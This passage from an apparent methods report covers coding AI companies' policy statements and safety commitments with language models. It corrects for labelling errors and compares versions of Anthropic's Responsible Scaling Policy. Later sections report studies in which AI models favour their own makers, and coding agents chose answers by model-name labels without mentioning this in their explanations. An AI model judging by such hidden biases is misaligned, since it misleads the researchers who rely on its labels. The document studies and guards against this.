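Carvão, who also led the work on the embedding instrument, coded all 10,068 responses with Yashiro and Jeloka at Harvard. They wanted to know whether members of the technology industry agree with one another and with civil society. They had the model assign each response a primary and a secondary "worldview" from a set of six in an earlier paper.

| Worldview | Main concern | Examples in the paper |
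|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Speed, competitiveness and less regulation | OpenAI, Meta, Amazon |
| Responsible AI Advocate | Fairness, transparency and accountability | Microsoft, IBM |
| Open AI Innovator | Open models and shared data | Meta, IBM |
| Safety Advocate | Catastrophic and long-term risks | Anthropic, Intel |
| Public Interest AI | Rights, consent and public welfare | Electronic Frontier Foundation |
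| National Security Hawk | Defence and strategic competition | Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon |

The researchers first compared two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models' labels matched about 99% of the time for type of institution (Big Tech, Small Tech or Civil Society) and about 85% of the time for worldview. Gemini was much cheaper, so the researchers used it for the full coding after adding counterexamples and rules for ambiguous cases to the prompt.

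Gemini also flagged 485 responses to discard as unserious, off-topic or too vague, such as "Please bring some data centers to Utah!" Another discarded response said that AI is a scam and has no place in America's future. That is arguably a position on AI policy, so a study of public opinion should count such responses separately.

The researchers then corrected a few of Gemini's labels by hand. For example, they moved a Microsoft engineer writing in a personal capacity and a nonprofit made up of technology companies from Big Tech to Civil Society. The final dataset has 16 responses from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech and 9,318 from Civil Society.

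Carvão and colleagues found that companies broadly agreed on American leadership and light regulation but differed on much else. They describe OpenAI as an accelerationist that wanted federal law to override a "patchwork" of state rules. Meta took a similar position on state laws, but also argued for open models and against export controls on them. They place Google in two camps because it wanted to override state laws on frontier models but also supported published documentation for models and rules proportionate to risk. They call Anthropic the "notable exception" to a general lack of safety advocacy, and also class it as a national security hawk because it supported strict export controls.

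These company descriptions are probably the most reliable part of the study. The researchers closely reviewed 45 responses themselves, including all 16 from Big Tech, so the descriptions don't depend only on Gemini's labels. They also published their full prompt and the coded data, so others can check both.

The comparison with civil society is harder to interpret because the "Civil Society" category includes individuals, governments, trade associations and companies such as JPMorgan and Boeing. Most of the responses came from individuals writing about copyright, so the model's totals for civil society mainly describe those individuals, not campaign groups or universities.

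### Why agreement between models is not accuracy

The 99% agreement on institution type is weak evidence that the models can tell institutions apart, because labelling every retained response "Civil Society" would match the final labels 97% of the time. The 85% agreement on worldview has a similar weakness, because the 16 Big Tech responses are under 0.2% of the total. If the comparison covered the whole docket, the models could have disagreed on all 16 without visibly changing the figure, but the paper doesn't report how many responses the comparison covered. The researchers also refined the prompt after the comparison, so neither figure describes the final coding.

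Two models can also make the same mistake. Suppose they agree on 85 of 100 responses, and a careful reader finds that 25 of those shared labels are wrong. Each model then has between 60 and 75 correct labels. Shared mistakes are especially likely when both models have the same prompt, because a bad rule in it will cause errors in both.

Broad categories are also harder to code than positions on a single proposal. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 public comments on a rule for shops that accept food benefits. Using a list of 17 themes written by experts, the models were 91% to 93% accurate on whether the commenter supported the rule, but 41% to 70% accurate on the comment's main theme. All four chose the same theme for only 30% of the comments. The Harvard worldviews are closer to themes than to positions on one rule, so high accuracy on a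 "for or against" question would not show that the worldview labels are right.

### The Institute for Progress coding

IFP excluded responses from individuals and kept 721 submissions from organisations, then used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from them. It tagged each recommendation with one or more of 20 topics. The most common topics were standards and regulation, infrastructure, and data and intellectual property.

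IFP found that frontier AI developers focused more than other organisations on deregulation, infrastructure and global engagement. It described them as "avoiding" ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. This result is the most relevant to softened safety language, and it is consistent with the Harvard finding that Anthropic was unusual in arguing for safety.

But "avoiding" suggests a deliberate choice, which a count of topics can't show. The finding also depends on how IFP defined its topics. Its "evidence of risks" topic includes proposals for required testing by developers or outside auditors, while its "security" topic includes mandatory security red-teaming. Anthropic's proposal to test models for national security risks could fit under either. Overall, 605 of the 4,784 recommendations, or 13%, concerned evidence of risks. If the frontier developers made 60 recommendations, 13% would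 be about 8, and moving three or four from "security" to "evidence of risks" could remove most of the gap between the developers and the average.

IFP's article doesn't name the model IFP used or report any comparison with human labels. The model's labels may be good enough for a search tool, which is how IFP presents its database, but they are a weak basis for claims about what companies left out. If the model missed a recommendation, the company would appear not to have made it. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract 13.6 million claims from comments on US regulations. They had people check 50 labels from each of eleven steps, and about 95% were correct.

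Even the number of organisations is uncertain. IAPP counted about 755 comments from organisations and academics in the same docket, 34 more than IFP. The difference is small, but a researcher combining the two analyses would need to know which submissions each included.

Extraction also tends to replace the original wording with a summary. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that promotes open-source software, reported that the database describes three recommendations from its joint submission, including "Encourage the development and adoption of Open Source AI". The summary identifies the topic, but researchers studying softening also need to know whether the original sentence used "must", "should" or "could", so the model should copy the sentence as well as summarise it.

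### How a coding rule could manufacture a softening

The Harvard team designed its prompt for one set of documents from 2025. Reusing it to compare companies' responses from 2023 and 2025 could falsely suggest that the companies had softened their language.

The biggest problem is a rule about American leadership. The researchers told the model to label a comment National Security Hawk if it emphasised American AI leadership in the context of international competition or the national interest. The model was to label such a comment Responsible AI only if it clearly centred on fairness or ethics, not just because it discussed accountability or the governance of risks.

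Suppose a company makes the same request in both years:

- In 2023, it writes: "The government should set standards for managing AI risks and hold developers accountable."
- In 2025, it writes: "To keep America ahead of its rivals, the government should set standards for managing AI risks and hold developers accountable."

The 2023 sentence fits Responsible AI Advocate. Under the rule, the 2025 sentence is labelled National Security Hawk, although the company is asking for the same thing. If ten companies repeated their requests and seven added the phrase about rivals, the share labelled Responsible AI Advocate would fall from 100% to 30%, and two models would probably agree on nearly every label.

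Companies had a reason to add such phrases in 2025, because the request from the White House and NITRD used the word "dominance" about America. Both Anthropic and OpenAI repeated the word on the first page of their submissions. The rule would therefore partly measure how closely each company echoed the government's wording.

Carvão and colleagues made no claim about change over time, and allowing only two labels per response helped them separate overlapping categories. The model could still choose Safety Advocate for a response about catastrophic risks, so the limit wouldn't remove all safety language from the results. But if a company wrote about leadership, deregulation and safety, the labels would leave out one of the three.

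The prompt also lists typical phrases for each worldview, with an instruction not to rely on them alone. These lists work as a small dictionary within the codebook and have the usual problems of dictionary methods. "Containment" is listed under both Safety Advocate and National Security Hawk. "Maintain global dominance" is listed under Accelerationist, while the leadership rule assigns "technological dominance" to National Security Hawk. "Safety act for AI" is listed as a national security phrase, but the venture capital firm True Ventures used it for a proposal to limit companies' liability. Phrases from 2025 may also fit documents from that year better than documents from 2023.

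The researchers also let the model use each file's name, which may include the company's name. This helps identify who submitted a response, but the same prompt asks for the worldview, so the model's answer could reflect its training data about Anthropic or Meta. To avoid this, one prompt could identify the author from the file name and full text, and a separate prompt could code the masked text.

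Studies of change are safer if they code the reason a passage gives separately from the request it makes. The model would answer one question about whether the passage appeals to American leadership and another about whether it asks for a binding rule on AI risks. In the example above, only the first answer would change between 2023 and 2025.

A researcher can also test the codebook by adding a sentence about American leadership to some 2023 passages, removing similar sentences from some 2025 passages, and coding the original and edited versions. If the labels for the company's requests change, the codebook needs revising before anyone uses it to compare the two years.

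### Coding testimony

A company chooses every sentence of a consultation response. At a hearing, it controls only its prepared statement, and legislators choose the questions. Many hearings also produce written answers to follow-up questions, which companies can draft more carefully than live replies. Researchers should code consultation responses, hearing testimony and written answers separately, and compare each over time only with text of the same kind.

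The first task is to identify who is speaking. Official transcripts mark each change of speaker, so a program can split the text at those marks before it goes to the model. If a researcher cuts the transcript into equal chunks, a senator's call for mandatory testing could share a chunk with an executive's reply, and the model might attribute the call to the executive. The researcher should record the speaker's name for each passage, even if the prompt labels the speaker only as "witness" or "questioner". If a witness says "I agree with my colleague", the model also needs the colleague's statement.

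A reply often makes no sense without the question. Suppose a senator asks, "Should the law require testing before release?" and the witness says, "Yes, I think so." A model given only the reply would label it "not addressed", but read with the question, the reply supports mandatory testing. The codebook should accept a clear yes as a position and record that the wording came from the questioner. "Testing is very important to us" doesn't answer the question, so it should not count as support.

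The wording of a question can also shape the reply. After a House hearing in June 2025, a written question asked Anthropic's Jack Clark what Congress should do to "require or incentivize safety evaluations of foreign AI systems" (U.S. Congress, 2025). This wording presupposes that Congress should act, offers two very different options, and covers only foreign systems. If a witness replied that Congress should "support safety evaluations", a coder could not tell which option the witness preferred, or whether the same rule should apply to American companies. The phrase "safety evaluations" would also be poor evidence of the company's own vocabulary, because it already appeared in the question.

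One solution is to add a field for where the idea came from:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Volunteered | The witness raised the proposal without being asked about it |
| Prompted, own words | The witness was asked about it and stated a position in different words |
| Prompted, repeated words | The witness accepted or repeated the questioner's wording |
| Not asked | Nobody asked, and the witness didn't raise it |

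The last code prevents a common error. Suppose legislators ask a company's executive about mandatory testing five times in 2023, and the executive supports it each time. If nobody asks in 2025, the count of supportive answers falls from five to zero, even though the executive never had to take a position that year. If legislators instead ask twice in 2025 and the executive avoids the question both times, the evidence of a change is much stronger. A study should therefore report how many questions concerned the proposal as well as how many answers supported it.

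What a company volunteers best shows what it wants to emphasise, while its answers to direct questions better show what it will accept or reject when pressed. Sam Altman's prepared statement for his 2025 testimony left out licensing, and he reportedly rejected prior approval in reply to a question. A single label for the whole hearing would hide the difference between what he volunteered and what he said when asked.

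## Checking and correcting codes made by language models

Suppose a researcher has a language model read 1,000 passages from companies' 2023 statements and 1,000 from 2025, and label each one that supports binding rules for AI. In this invented example, 40% of the passages actually support binding rules in both years, so the companies have not softened their position. But their wording has changed from "the law should require testing" in 2023 to "federal pre-emption should come with testing obligations" in 2025, and the model often misses the newer wording.

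The model's sensitivity, or recall, falls from 90% to 70%. Its specificity, the share of the other passages it correctly leaves unlabelled, is 90% in both years.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive passages, correctly labelled | 400 × 90% = 360 | 400 × 70% = 280 |
| Other passages, wrongly labelled | 600 × 10% = 60 | 600 × 10% = 60 |
| Total labelled supportive | 420 | 340 |
| Measured share | 42% | 34% |

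With samples this large, a fall of eight points would pass a standard significance test, and the researcher would report a softening that never happened. The usual checks would not reveal this error. The model labels 86% of the passages correctly overall, and a second model could agree with it on 85% of labels, as in the Harvard coding, while missing the same new wording.

### Correcting the share

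The measured share combines correct labels with false alarms:

measured share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out this derivation and credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. For 2023, the formula gives (0.42 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1), which is 0.32/0.80, or 40%. For 2025, it gives (0.34 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1), which is 0.24/0.60, also 40%.

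As with a dictionary, the researcher needs separate error rates for each year. Someone who pooled the hand-coded passages from both years would estimate a sensitivity of 80% and get corrected shares of 45.7% and 34.3%. The false drop would grow from 8 points to more than 11, making the corrected comparison less accurate than the uncorrected one.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied this correction after using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, the model had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%. The study assumed that these rates held for all 65,704 pairs, and listed this as a limitation. A study of change over time can't safely make that assumption.

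The formula is also unreliable when its denominator is small. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 55%, the denominator is 0.15, so a one-point error in the measured share becomes an error of nearly seven points in the corrected share. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that confidence intervals can widen sharply in such cases.

Too few hand labels cause similar problems. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a check of whether AI-recommended items were in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, the specificity estimate was based on three hand-labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

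Even a sound correction may leave too much uncertainty to support a conclusion. When *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two groups separately, the interval for the difference between them ran from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points. The study also counted how many labels would have to change to erase each uncorrected difference. One comparison needed only 7 changes among 600 labels, and another needed 50. This count is an easy way to spot a fragile result, but a high count doesn't rule out a systematic error. In the invented example above, the drop isn't real, yet erasing it would take 80 changes.

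### How often wrong labels lead to wrong conclusions

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often errors in a model's labels change a study's conclusion. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 labelling tasks from published social science research. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

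In one study, researchers ran each test with human labels and again with language models' labels. They counted a result from a model's labels as wrong if it showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed a difference that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction. Labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases, and labels from the smallest models did so in about 50%.

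These percentages give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. When there was no real difference, GPT-4o's labels produced a false one 26% of the time. When there was a real difference, they missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Labels assigned at random led to wrong conclusions about 53% of the time, mostly by missing real differences.

The name "LLM hacking" comes from p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. A researcher can do the same by trying different models and prompts. Baumann and colleagues tested combinations of these and found that at least one produced a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, and at least one reversed the direction of the difference for 68% of the hypotheses where it was real.

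Even a model and prompt that scored 96% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time on one task. Error rates were highest for results close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, where they approached 70%.

Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If human labels give a p-value of 0.049 and a model's labels give 0.051, only the first result is significant at the 5% level, although the two are nearly identical. Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates changed little when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results.

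The age of the models matters more, because the study covered Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and 3, Gemma 3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all well behind current models. It also limited each answer to 20 tokens, which left no room for written reasoning.

### Newer models and ambiguous passages

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on yes-or-no coding tasks based on 14 political science studies. The three researchers, all doctoral students, coded the same texts with the same codebooks without discussing difficult cases.

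On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest agreed with them at an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the students' alpha was 0.28, and the same models' alphas with them were between 0.29 and 0.44. The models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. But the students had no training or practice round, and a trained team would probably have set a higher standard.

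The models also tended to disagree with people on the same texts that people disagreed about among themselves. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched one student's label about 89% of the time when the other two students agreed with each other, but only 66% when they didn't. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that many apparent model errors come from ambiguous texts or unclear rules, and that researchers shouldn't automatically treat the human label as correct.

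That is a fair objection to studies that treat human labels as the truth, but it doesn't show that newer models avoid the problem Baumann and colleagues found. Nakamura and colleagues measured agreement on labels and did not test whether a study's conclusions would still hold. In the invented example, the model agrees with a careful reader on 82% of the 2025 passages and still produces a false trend. The 31% figure may well be too high for current models, but that wouldn't mean the risk has gone.

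Their most useful practical result came from rewriting the codebook for one task, with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. The students' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models improved too, although two small older ones did worse with the longer instructions.

Some passages will remain ambiguous under any codebook. Nakamura and colleagues suggest calculating the result twice, once counting every ambiguous passage as a "no" and once as a "yes". Suppose that 30 of 100 passages from 2023 clearly support binding rules and 15 are ambiguous, while 24 of 100 passages from 2025 clearly support them and 14 are ambiguous. The share supporting binding rules is then between 30% and 45% in 2023 and between 24% and 38% in 2025. These ranges overlap, so the apparent fall depends on how the coders read the ambiguous passages.

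To find ambiguous passages without reading the whole corpus, a researcher can have several models code it and then read the passages where the models disagree. People still need to review a random sample, because models can all agree on a passage that a careful reader would find ambiguous.

### Using a random hand-coded sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a correction that doesn't require estimates of sensitivity and specificity. A person codes a random sample of the passages, and the model codes all of them. The researcher measures the model's average error on the sample and subtracts it from the model's result for the rest:

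estimate = model's share in the other passages − (model's share in the sample − person's share in the sample)

Suppose a person codes a random 100 of the 1,000 passages from 2025 and labels 40 of them supportive. The model finds 28 of those 40 and wrongly includes 6 others, so it labels 34% of the sample supportive. If it also labels 34% of the other 900 passages supportive, the corrected estimate is 34% − (34% − 40%) = 40%. For 2023, the calculation is 42% − (42% − 40%) = 40%.

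The method also gives a 95% confidence interval:

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the model's errors / n + variance of the model's labels / N)

Here n is the number of passages in the sample and N is the number of other passages. An error is the model's label minus the person's. In 2025 there are 12 misses (−1 each), 6 false alarms (+1 each) and 82 correct labels (0). The variance is 0.176 for the errors and 0.224 for the model's labels, so the interval extends 1.96 × √(0.176/100 + 0.224/900), or about 9 points, on either side of the estimate.

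The table compares four ways of analysing the same invented data, with 95% intervals in percentage points.

| Method | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's labels, uncorrected | 42% ± 3 | 34% ± 3 | −8 ± 4 |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 40% ± 8 | 40% ± 13 | 0 ± 16 |
| 100 hand labels a year, no model | 40% ± 10 | 40% ± 10 | 0 ± 14 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 40% ± 7 | 40% ± 9 | 0 ± 11 |

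The uncorrected labels have the narrowest interval and are the only ones that give the wrong answer. A larger corpus would narrow the interval further without correcting the error.

Correcting by sensitivity and specificity gives a worse estimate here than using the hand codes alone, because it uses the hand-coded sample only to estimate error rates and discards the direct evidence that 40 of the 100 passages were supportive. The correction is more useful when the error rates come from a different set of documents, although the researcher then has to assume that the model makes errors at the same rates in both sets.

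Of the three methods that give the right answer, prediction-powered inference has the narrowest interval, but that interval still includes a real fall of ten points. The intervals also assume that passages are independent, so a study of a few long documents would have more uncertainty than the table shows. These corrections are most useful for collections that are too large to read.

If a model is poor, prediction-powered inference can give a wider interval than hand labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a weight, λ, on the model's contribution. Setting λ to 0 uses only the hand labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. For the 2025 passages, the best weight is about 0.6, which narrows the interval from ±8.8 points to ±7.8.

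### Design-based supervised learning

A researcher may want to compare companies and years while allowing for genre, which requires a regression. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning for this purpose. In a simulation, they found that labels with 90% accuracy could produce 95% intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. Their method replaces each passage's label with a corrected one:

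corrected label = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

Here g is a prediction of the person's label, based on the model's label and any other useful information. Y is the label the person gave. R is 1 if a person coded the passage and 0 if nobody did, and π is the probability that the researcher selects the passage for hand coding.

In the simplest version, g is just the model's label. With 100 of 1,000 passages in the sample, π is 0.1, and there are three possible results:

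- A passage that nobody hand-coded, or that the model labelled correctly, keeps the model's label of 0 or 1.
- A supportive passage that the model missed gets 0 + 10 × (1 − 0), or 10.
- A false alarm gets 1 + 10 × (0 − 1), or −9.

Each error in the sample stands for about ten in the whole corpus, so a label of −9 is meaningful only in combination with other labels. In 2025 the model labelled 340 passages supportive. The 12 misses in the sample add 120 to that total and the 6 false alarms subtract 60, giving 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. The researcher can use the corrected labels in the regression.

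The probability of selection can differ between passages. A researcher could hand-code half of the passages that mention regulation and one in twenty of the others, which would find more examples of a rare position. The researcher must know each probability, and none can be zero. Checking only the passages that look suspicious would break this rule, because errors elsewhere would have no chance of being found.

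### What the corrections cost

Baumann and colleagues also tested design-based supervised learning and a similar method called confidence-driven inference, which selects more passages for human labeling where the model is likely to be wrong. Both greatly reduced false positives, but they missed real differences more often than an uncorrected mixture of human and model labels did, by up to 60 percentage points.

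Using 100 human labels and no model gave a false-positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% for the uncorrected mixture. This supports the paper's headline claim that 100 human labels beat 100,000 from a model, but only for avoiding false positives, because a sample of 100 will miss many small differences. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20%, lower on average than for any method that used model labels.

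The invented example is more favorable to prediction-powered inference because its model is fairly accurate and its corpus is much larger than its sample. The interval's width depends mainly on the model's errors, so these corrections should become more useful as models improve.

The results support different standards for different claims about softening. A critic who says that a company has softened its position should use a method with few false positives. A company that cites a corrected result of "no significant change" should also report the confidence interval, since the method may have missed a real change.

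All of these methods treat the hand labels as correct, but people make mistakes too. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) propose a version for studies in which two people code the sample and an expert settles some of the labels. It uses the expert's labels to correct the coders' labels, then uses those corrected labels to correct the model's. In tests, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the passages the expert had reviewed.

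The expert needs to review some passages the coders agreed on, as well as those they disagreed on, because two people can make the same mistake. The human coders also shouldn't see the model's label. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form showed the model's verdict, which could have biased the human labels towards it.

### When a company's own model does the coding

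It may matter if the language model coding the statements was made by one of the companies being studied. The best evidence on this comes from Finke and Casper's test of how models discuss negative news stories about companies. They used 25 question templates, including whether a story was grounds for boycotting the company and whether it was a reason for more regulation. Judge models scored how favourably each response treated the company.

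The table shows how much more favourable each company's models were to their maker than to others, after allowing for differences between models, stories and questions. A score of 1 would mean the models were entirely favourable to their maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else.

| Maker | Favouritism | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
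| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four effects are statistically clear, but those for Anthropic and OpenAI are small. Models from the same company also differed. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.133, while the newer V4 Pro scored 0.048. Finke and Casper note that the newest models from these four companies were the least partial, though the difference for OpenAI was tiny (0.031 for GPT-5.5 and 0.032 for GPT-4o). They also suggest that newer models may be better at recognising a test.

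Coding a policy with a codebook is a much narrower task than discussing the news, so bias in policy coding can only be inferred from these results. A secondary analysis in the same study examined a task closer to policy coding, in which the judge models scored responses with a written rubric and had information about which company each story concerned. None showed a significant bias when the story was about its own maker, with estimates ranging from −0.005 to 0.016. This is reassuring, although scoring an essay about a company is different from deciding whether the company's promise is binding.

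Another experiment, in *Value Leakage*, did find bias in a grading task. Coding agents chose the best of four answers in a file. The same model had written all four, but the researchers labelled them at random with different models' names, so an unbiased agent would have chosen each name 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code chose answers labelled Claude 3 Opus 37% of the time and those labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time. OpenAI's Codex favoured the GPT-4o label on a set of general questions but not on the proofs.

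The researchers then asked the agents to load only the columns suitable for a fair assessment, which removed the bias from Claude Code but not from Codex. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed it from both. This suggests that deleting company names from the file is safer than asking a model to ignore them. Reading the agents' explanations wouldn't have revealed the bias, because none of the messages the researchers checked mentioned using the labels.

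A model's instructions can also lead it to favour a company. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models favoured the company linked to whatever identity the researchers gave them, including a fictional one. A coding prompt should therefore not tell the model its name or who made it. Chat apps often include this information automatically, which is a reason to use the model through a programming interface instead.

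### How maker bias could hide a softening

If a model favours its maker by the same amount every year, the bias will distort comparisons between companies but cancel out when the researcher measures one company's change over time. But the bias may change if the company's statements become more or less ambiguous, because ambiguous passages leave more room for it.

Suppose 5 of a company's 100 passages are ambiguous in 2023 and 20 of 100 in 2025. A neutral coder would label half of the ambiguous passages as binding, but the company's own model labels 80% of them that way. This bias adds 1.5 percentage points to the company's share of binding passages in 2023 and 6 points in 2025. The model's labels would therefore understate the softening by 4.5 points, even though it labels ambiguous passages as binding at the same rate in both years.

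The simplest precaution is to use a model whose maker isn't one of the companies being studied. A researcher studying American companies, for example, could use Alibaba's Qwen models, which showed no clear favouritism in Finke and Casper's test. The researcher would still need to check the models' accuracy.

If that isn't practical, the researcher can have models from two different companies code the same passages, with company names removed. Suppose Claude labels 60% of Anthropic's passages and 50% of OpenAI's as binding, while GPT labels 56% and 54%. The gap between the companies is 10 points in Claude's labels and 2 points in GPT's. This difference doesn't show which model is biased, and both could be. The researcher needs a hand-coded random sample of each company's passages to find out, and can use the same samples to correct the percentages.

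### What to report

Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers publish every model and prompt they tried and fix their choices in advance. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) includes methods for carrying labelling errors through to the final analysis. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise recommends a corrected figure with a confidence interval. A study of softened safety language should report:

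- the exact version and settings of each model, and every prompt tried, including those the researcher rejected
- the final codebook, and the date on which the researcher fixed it
- the number of companies and documents, as well as the number of passages
- how the researcher selected passages for hand coding, and the probability of selecting each one
- how many people coded the sample, how well they agreed before discussing it, and whether they could see the company, year or model's label
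- sensitivity and specificity for each year and company, with the number of hand-coded passages behind each figure
- the uncorrected and corrected results side by side, with confidence intervals
- the result when every ambiguous passage counts as a "yes", and when every one counts as a "no"
- results from at least two makers' models, including how each labelled its own maker's passages
- how many labels changed when the researcher removed company names
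- all the human and model labels, with the code for the analysis, so that others can repeat it

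## Judging whether changed words mean a changed commitment

In April 2026 Anthropic added wording about pausing to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework for handling catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic explained that it was already free to pause development whenever it saw fit, even if the policy didn't require it, and that the new text makes this clear. A word count, a diff or an accurate language model would correctly find new language about pausing, even though Anthropic had taken on no new duty to pause.

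Word frequency is a weak sign of commitment, because a company can write fifty sentences about safety without promising anything, while a single sentence can be binding. OpenAI's website used "safe" far more often in 2024 than in 2023, but the increase doesn't show what OpenAI would have to do if a model failed a safety test. To find out whether a commitment has changed, a researcher has to examine each part of the sentence that states it.

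### A coding scheme for commitments

A commitment binds a named actor to a specified action under stated conditions, so that people could recognise a breach. The scheme below splits this definition into seven fields and scores each from 0 to 2.

| Field | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | A named company or officer | Several parties, with no clear division of duties | Nobody in particular |
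| Action | Specific enough to tell whether it happened | A general direction, such as "strengthen" | Only a value or a hope |
| Trigger | An observable event, or the duty always applies | Defined, but the company judges whether it has occurred | Undefined |
| Strength of verb | "Will", "must" or plain present | "Aim to" or "intend to" | "May" or "could" |
| Deadline | A date or fixed interval | Tied to another event | None |
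| Who verifies | Outsiders can check the result | Outsiders check part of it | Only the company |
| Who may waive it | Nobody, short of publicly amending the policy | The company, under stated conditions | The company, at its own discretion |

A clause on pausing from each of two versions of Anthropic's policy shows how this works.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) covered what the company would do if a model needed ASL-3 security, which is meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing it. If Anthropic couldn't provide that security immediately, it would not train another model of equal or greater capability. If a model in training reached that capability, the company promised, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

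Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. Its nearest equivalent to the earlier commitment applies when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Under those conditions, Anthropic must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment "as needed" until it has one.

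| Field | Version 2.2: pause training | Version 3.0: delay when in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | 2: Anthropic | 2: Anthropic |
| Action | 2: stop training | 1: delay "as needed" |
| Trigger | 1: Anthropic compares the two models | 1: Anthropic judges its own model and its rivals' progress |
| Strength of verb | 2: "will" | 2: "will" |
| Deadline | 1: lasts until the security is in place | 1: lasts until Anthropic can make the argument |
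| Who verifies | 1: yearly outside review of procedure | 1: the same, plus outside review of some risk reports |
| Who may waive it | 1: Anthropic, if a rival goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | 0: Anthropic, once it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Total | 10 | 8 |

Both passages use the verb "will," so a study that coded only verbs would find no change. A search for "pause" would mislead in a different way, because Anthropic switched to "delay" when describing its own duties.

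Some of these scores are debatable. Another coder might give the newer clause 0 for its trigger, since outsiders can't see what rival companies are about to build. Two people should therefore score each clause independently and publish the score for each field along with the total. The total is the least useful of these numbers because it gives a missing deadline the same weight as a missing safeguard against waivers and doesn't account for how often a clause would apply. A two-point drop might reflect a trivial change or the loss of most of the promise.

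### What Anthropic would have to do under each version

A better test is to list the situations a company might face and work out what each version requires. Suppose Anthropic is developing a highly capable model and can't make its safeguards good enough. The pause clause in version 2.2 covered only one level of security, so the middle column below is based on the policy's general promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

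| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No competitor is close | Hold back | Delay |
| Competitors are close, and all have strong safeguards | Hold back | Delay until it matches them |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Hold back, or lower its own requirements and press the US government to regulate | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic can't tell | Hold back | Use its best judgment |

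The important differences are in the bottom two rows. Anthropic used to have to hold back unless a careless rival gave it a reason not to. It now has to delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors, so it no longer has to hold back when it is uncertain about them. In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic describes a scenario in which one developer pauses while others move ahead without strong protections, and calls it likely enough to prepare for.

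Critics who say that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause are therefore mostly right about the text. The Midas Project calls that promise the policy's core commitment. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if adequate protections weren't ready before the next level of capability. Anthropic itself says it can no longer commit to following its strictest recommendations regardless of what others do.

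But the old promise had more gaps than its reputation suggests. A footnote already contained the exception for careless rivals. The promise was also unfinished, because version 2.2 required at least "ASL-4" security for models that could dramatically speed up AI research, and Anthropic had yet to specify that level in detail. In its post on the new version, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet. A diff would then have shown only some new definitions, with every "will" unchanged.

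Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Version 3.4, released in July 2026, still has the appendix on competitors that contains the delay clauses. A study of the current policy should code that version.

### Stricter reporting

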